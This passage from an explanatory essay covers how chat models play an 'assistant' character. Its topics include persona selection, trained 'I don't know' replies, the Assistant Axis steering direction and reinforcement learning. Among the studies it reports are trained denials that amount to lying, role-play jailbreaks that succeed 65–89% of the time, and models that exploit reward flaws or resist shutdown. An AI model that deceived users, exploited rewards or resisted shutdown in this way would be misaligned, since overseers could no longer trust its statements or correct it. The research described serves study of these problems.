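Zhang suggests that models may instead write as an author who sees the whole scene. Fiction often translates foreign speech for the reader and reports what characters fail to notice. In a test of this idea, the 11 public models wrote the same lines in the role of the scene's author instead of the character. Net use was 76 points for foreign speech and 81 for unheard speech, close to the 82 and 87 points in role-play on the same question. When the models narrated the scene, they revealed the hidden facts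 almost every time.

These results fit the explanation but don't establish it. The model could see the fact under every instruction, so a model that simply repeated what it saw would also reveal the fact about equally often as author and as character. A competent author also keeps track of who knows what, as a base model did in the single story of Linda and David. Someone who reads that Mira heard nothing would not expect her to mention the glove, so a good predictor of fiction should usually leave it out of what she says. Few stories contain a structured record of who can hear whom, and models may be worse at applying what they learned from fiction to such a record. This could help explain why the layout matters so much, but not why different models are sensitive to different features.

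Comparing a base model with the chat model made from it would help decide between these explanations. The role-play studies by Zhang, Han and colleagues, and Tang and colleagues tested only chat models. Researchers could give both models Mira's scene and its twin, each as an ordinary story and as a structured record. If post-training causes the leaks, the base model should leak less in both formats. If the leaks come from training on fiction, the base model should leak at least as much as the chat model, particularly in the story. If a visible fact is enough to cause a leak, both models should leak about equally, and most often when the companion asks what Alex said.

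## What changes when a model is trained to play one assistant

A base model has no default character and will write lines for Sam, his teacher or Dr. Seward, depending on the prompt. Post-training gives it a default, a helpful assistant that replies to users. On one influential account, a chat model is still writing a character's lines, and post-training mainly determines which character. If so, the assistant, like Sam, can give answers that differ from what the model knows.

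### From many characters to one

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's replies, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. According to the RLHF Book, a course on the method, the blogger Scott Alexander argued in January 2023 that a simulator punished for playing bad characters will start playing good ones, and that in the end "it only ever simulates one character", a helpful, harmless and honest assistant.

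In *the void*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2025) says that this character began as little more than a sketch. In a LessWrong discussion of the essay, nostalgebraist attributes most of the assistant's noticeable qualities either to choices people made early on, perhaps thoughtlessly, or to models filling in details that nobody had specified. What the assistant knows is one of those unspecified details. Readers can infer roughly what Sam can do when a story introduces him as a seven-year-old, but they can infer much less about a character from the words "AI assistant".

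Marks and colleagues turned the idea into a more exact claim, the persona selection model. Pre-training gives a model a probability distribution over characters, including many guesses about what the assistant is like. Each training example pairs a user's message x with a reply y. Guesses that predicted y gain weight, and guesses that predicted something else lose it:

P(character | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, character) × P(character)

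The calculation with the expert, the average pupil and the struggling pupil applies to training as well as to conversation. If their starting weights are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 and the training examples contain ten right answers, the expert's weight rises to 0.96, and the chance that the next answer is right rises from 0.60 to 0.97. The result is still a distribution, so the prompt and random sampling still affect which version of the assistant appears. Marks and colleagues recommend predicting what the system will do by asking what the assistant would do.

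They call this view a useful mental model, claim no originality for it and are unsure how much of a chat model's behaviour it explains. On this view, post-training can still teach new abilities, and the model can still drop out of character. They think the evidence counts somewhat against the strictest version, in which further training only reweights characters.

Their best evidence comes from the unexpected side effects of training. One model, trained to use archaic names for birds, also began to give the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the 1880s. Bird names have nothing to do with the number of states, but someone who uses the old names may well be living in the 19th century. The model could presumably still give the modern number under another prompt. If so, training had created a new gap between the model's knowledge and its character's.

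A commenter on the post objected that the account could have explained the opposite results equally well. Models trained to write insecure code can become malicious in general, which the account attributes to malicious people writing such code. If the models had stayed harmless, a defender could have said that most insecure code comes from well-meaning people who don't know better. A co-author of the post replied that the training examples looked deliberately harmful, and that he would never have counted a null result in the account's favour. The objection is reasonable for the insecure code but weaker for the old bird names, which could hardly be evidence of a modern speaker. Predictions made before an experiment would be more convincing than either example.

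### "I don't know" as a line that training shaped

Developers reward accurate replies during post-training, which should narrow the gap between what a model can retrieve and what the assistant says. Most of a chatbot's knowledge of the world comes from the base model, as *preface to simulacra and simulators* points out, and the assistant is a character who passes it on. A chat model asked for 17 + 25, with no mention of Sam, will answer 42.

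The assistant's "I don't know" is harder to interpret than a person's, which is usually a report about her memory. Training can make a model more likely to write "I don't know" whether or not it has the answer.

Marks and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary characters, again called Alice and Bob. Alice's knowledge runs to 2025 and Bob's only to 2020. Developers train the model to answer well in general but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play an Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob, who honestly doesn't know, whenever the Olympics come up. The user reads the same denial either way, and the model could still name the winners if it played an honest Alice.

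Researchers already write such denials for models. Machine unlearning is meant to remove particular facts from a trained model, and *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) lists stock replies for this purpose, including "I'm drawing a blank on that one" and "That hasn't been included in my training data." The second reply is false if the model learned the fact before researchers tried to remove it.

Base models don't seem to express more uncertainty when they lack knowledge. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) put familiar and unfamiliar factual questions to small English, Japanese and classical Chinese models not trained on human feedback. It sampled 30 replies to each question and counted phrases such as "not sure" and "perhaps". No model expressed significantly more uncertainty about the unfamiliar questions. The Chinese model used phrases like "this foolish minister does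 not know" on familiar topics, because courtiers in its training text wrote that way out of politeness.

The paper also found that the models gave lower probability to unfamiliar material, but this does not justify its conclusion that they "know" they don't know and never say so. The probabilities were measured on a different set of prompts, and a model can give a text low probability without representing its own ignorance. The models were also very small by current standards, so larger base models may do better.

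Testing whether a chat model can answer questions it claims not to know takes two separate runs. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses one prompt to ask whether the model knows the answer to a question and another to ask the question itself. If the model answers no in the first run but gives the correct answer in the second, its claim of ignorance doesn't match what it can retrieve. A few such mismatches could be lucky guesses, and others could reflect caution, because the prompt instructs the model to answer no if it is uncertain. For example, if a model correctly answers 30% of the questions it claims not to know and 90% of those it claims to know, its claims are informative but understate what it knows.

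Earlier results are mixed on whether "I don't know" reflects the model's own ignorance. In Davis's test, GPT-3's "I don't know" was appropriate, since it got the same questions wrong when it didn't have that option. But when the Wharton chat models declined questions outside their assigned field, they were playing an expert who wouldn't know the answer, so their refusals were little evidence of what the models themselves didn't know.

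A chat model can contradict an answer it has just written. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8. It confirmed the sum in its reasoning, but began its reply by calling the sum incorrect, then apologised and reversed itself. They attribute this to a strong bias towards "no" on simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic. Their best guess is that the model predicts that the assistant will both suspect a trick question and be knowledgeable, but fails to combine the two.

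The assistant may also leave out a fact without claiming not to know it. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) compared characters that ran on the same model and differed only in their descriptions. The characters' factual answers were equally accurate, but some characters gave more complete answers than others.

These results show why an assistant's "I don't know" is weak evidence that the model lacks an answer, though none of them measures how often a current assistant's statements of ignorance are wrong. Marks and colleagues think training can make the problem worse. They expect an assistant trained to deny knowing its hidden instructions to become more willing to lie in general, and they would rather developers train it to say that it can't share them.

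### Three readings of a false statement

An assistant can also say something false with complete confidence. Shanahan and colleagues distinguish three kinds of false statement: invention, a false statement made in good faith, and role-played deception. They think only invention applies literally to the system, because the other two require beliefs or intentions, which they attribute to the character. The vending-machine example in the table comes from Marks and colleagues, and the other examples, about football and a car dealer, come from Shanahan and colleagues.

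| Reading | Example | Regenerating the reply should give | Asking as someone else should give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | A Claude model running a vending machine business tells a customer that it is wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie | A different outfit each time | More outfits |
| False statement in good faith | A model trained before the 2022 World Cup final names France as champions | France each time | France again |
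| Role-played deception | A dealer lies about a car's age to a buyer who doesn't know it | Possibly the same lie each time | The true age, if this buyer already knows it |

Regenerating the reply helps only with ordinary sampling, since greedy decoding will repeat an invented outfit word for word.

Post-training creates a case that both checks misclassify. A model trained to deny all knowledge of the 2024 Olympics may give the same denial on every run and to every listener, which looks like a real gap in its knowledge. The tester would need to change the speaker instead, for example by asking for a sports reporter's account of the closing ceremony. An ordinary "I don't know" can be tested the same way. If a few regenerated replies contain the same correct answer, and guessing is an unlikely explanation, the model has some knowledge of the fact.

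### A direction that marks the assistant

If the assistant is one character among many, its place among them might be visible inside the network. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for it in three chat models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They asked each model to play 275 roles, such as an editor, a jester and a ghost. Each role had five versions of its instructions and 240 questions, which gave 1,200 replies per role. The team used another language model to identify replies that were out of character and discarded them. For each role, they averaged the network's internal state at a middle layer over the words of the remaining replies.

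They next looked for the directions along which these averages differed most. The leading direction was similar in all three models, with bards, ghosts and other fantastical characters at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The team also averaged the network's state when it answered as the assistant. With the two most extreme roles on each direction placed at 0 and 1, the assistant's average was 0.03 from one end of the leading direction. It was at least 0.27 from either end of each of the next nine.

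The Assistant Axis itself comes from a subtraction:

v = (average state as the assistant) − (average state in the other roles)

Like Karvonen's skill vector, it can be added to push the model towards the assistant or subtracted to push the model away. When Lu and colleagues told Qwen that it was a debugger and asked its name, it normally said that it was Qwen, a language model. After a push away from the assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger pushes often produced mystical or theatrical speech.

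The axis also affected what the models were willing to do. Instructions to play a character who would help with harmful requests succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, and a push towards the assistant significantly lowered that rate. In Qwen and Llama, the team also tried intervening only when the state fell below a threshold τ on the axis:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

With v scaled to length 1, a state that measures 3 when the threshold is 5 moves up to 5, while a state at 6 stays where it is. This adjustment cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests that included general knowledge and school mathematics. But the adjustment only keeps the model near the character it already plays on such tests. To learn whether characters further along the axis answer fewer questions correctly, researchers would have to push the model away from the assistant and ask it factual questions.

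Models also moved along the axis without being told to play a role. They stayed near the assistant in conversations about coding and writing, but drifted away when simulated users talked about emotional problems or asked about the model's awareness. The user's latest message predicted the model's position well. So the character may change somewhat during a conversation even if the user didn't ask for a change.

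Lu and colleagues tested base models and found signs that much of the assistant exists before post-training. They took the axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and applied it to the base versions as those models continued openings such as "My job is to". Pushing the base models towards the assistant produced more therapists and consultants and fewer speakers with a religious purpose. The speakers also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful. Lu and colleagues conclude that the assistant comes mostly from helpful human characters, and that the idea of being an AI came later.

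*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) also found that directions for character traits, taken from a model partway through pre-training, still changed the behaviour of the finished chat model. These results support the claim that post-training reuses existing characters, but they don't rule out that it also adds something else.

### Whether the account survives reinforcement learning

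Shanahan and colleagues warned in 2023 that the distinction between simulator and character might start to break down under reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results rather than for matching text. The more reinforcement learning a model undergoes, the less reason we have to expect it to behave like anyone in its training data. Marks and colleagues point out that networks with no pre-training have become superhuman at chess and Go through reinforcement learning alone. Since those networks didn't learn by imitating anyone, describing a character doesn't explain their skill.

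The evidence that language models gain abilities in this way is mixed. Marks and colleagues cite a study in which small pre-trained models seemed to learn difficult chess puzzles from scratch, and another in which models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes. They can fit a new ability into their account by saying that the model has learned that the assistant has it. But if they can say this about any ability, the account doesn't predict which abilities the assistant will have.

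Reinforcement learning might also produce aims that belong to no character. In a hypothetical example, a model rewarded for keeping users engaged could learn to switch characters whenever a user seems bored. The system would then pursue engagement even though none of its characters cared about it. A commenter on *the void* saw signs of a mismatch in existing models, some of which exploit flaws in their reward or resist being shut down, while the assistant, when asked, says it wouldn't resist.

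Post-training affects more than the assistant's own lines. Marks and colleagues wrote a message in which a user promised a harmless task if a coin landed heads and a very harmful one if it landed tails, and they ended the message just before the result. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the user's message, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions, it favoured the result that led to the task the assistant prefers, while its base model gave the two results roughly equal odds.

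*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) found the same bias in Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3. In OLMo 3, whose developers released checkpoints from each stage of training, the bias appeared in the Instruct version when training began to use pairs of better and worse replies. It never appeared in the Think version, so post-training doesn't always cause it.

The bias is evidence against the view that a chat model merely predicts text with different characters in it. It could mean that the network has preferences of its own, or that the assistant's traits carry over to every speaker the model writes. If the traits carry over, a chat model's Sam may be too good at sums because the model gives him some of the assistant's competence. That would fit Marklová's suggestion that post-training made GPT-4's toddlers answer like adults.

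Defenders of the character account cite how Claude Opus 4.6 behaves outside conversations. Given "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it treated the words as part of a data file and continued the file, as a base model might. A hidden agent with its own aims would presumably leave more traces in such text. Marks and colleagues also say the account did not seem to become less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. This is an impression, however, and they expect much more training to allow more behaviour that no character explains.

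A co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario about the development of advanced AI, takes an intermediate position in the comments on their post. He expects reinforcement learning to distort the assistant gradually, until distinguishing it from the model makes little sense. There would be no second agent behind the character, but the character would no longer resemble anyone in the training data. Asking what a helpful person would do would then become a less and less reliable way to predict the assistant's behavior.

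Researchers could test for a gap between model and character by checking whether the assistant's description of its abilities stays accurate after training. They could use reinforcement learning to teach a model a skill that its base version does not show under any prompt they try, without ever mentioning the skill in words, and then ask the assistant whether it has the skill. If the model has learned that the assistant can do this, as the character account holds, the assistant should say yes. If it says no and then does the task, the training has added the ability to the model but not to the character.
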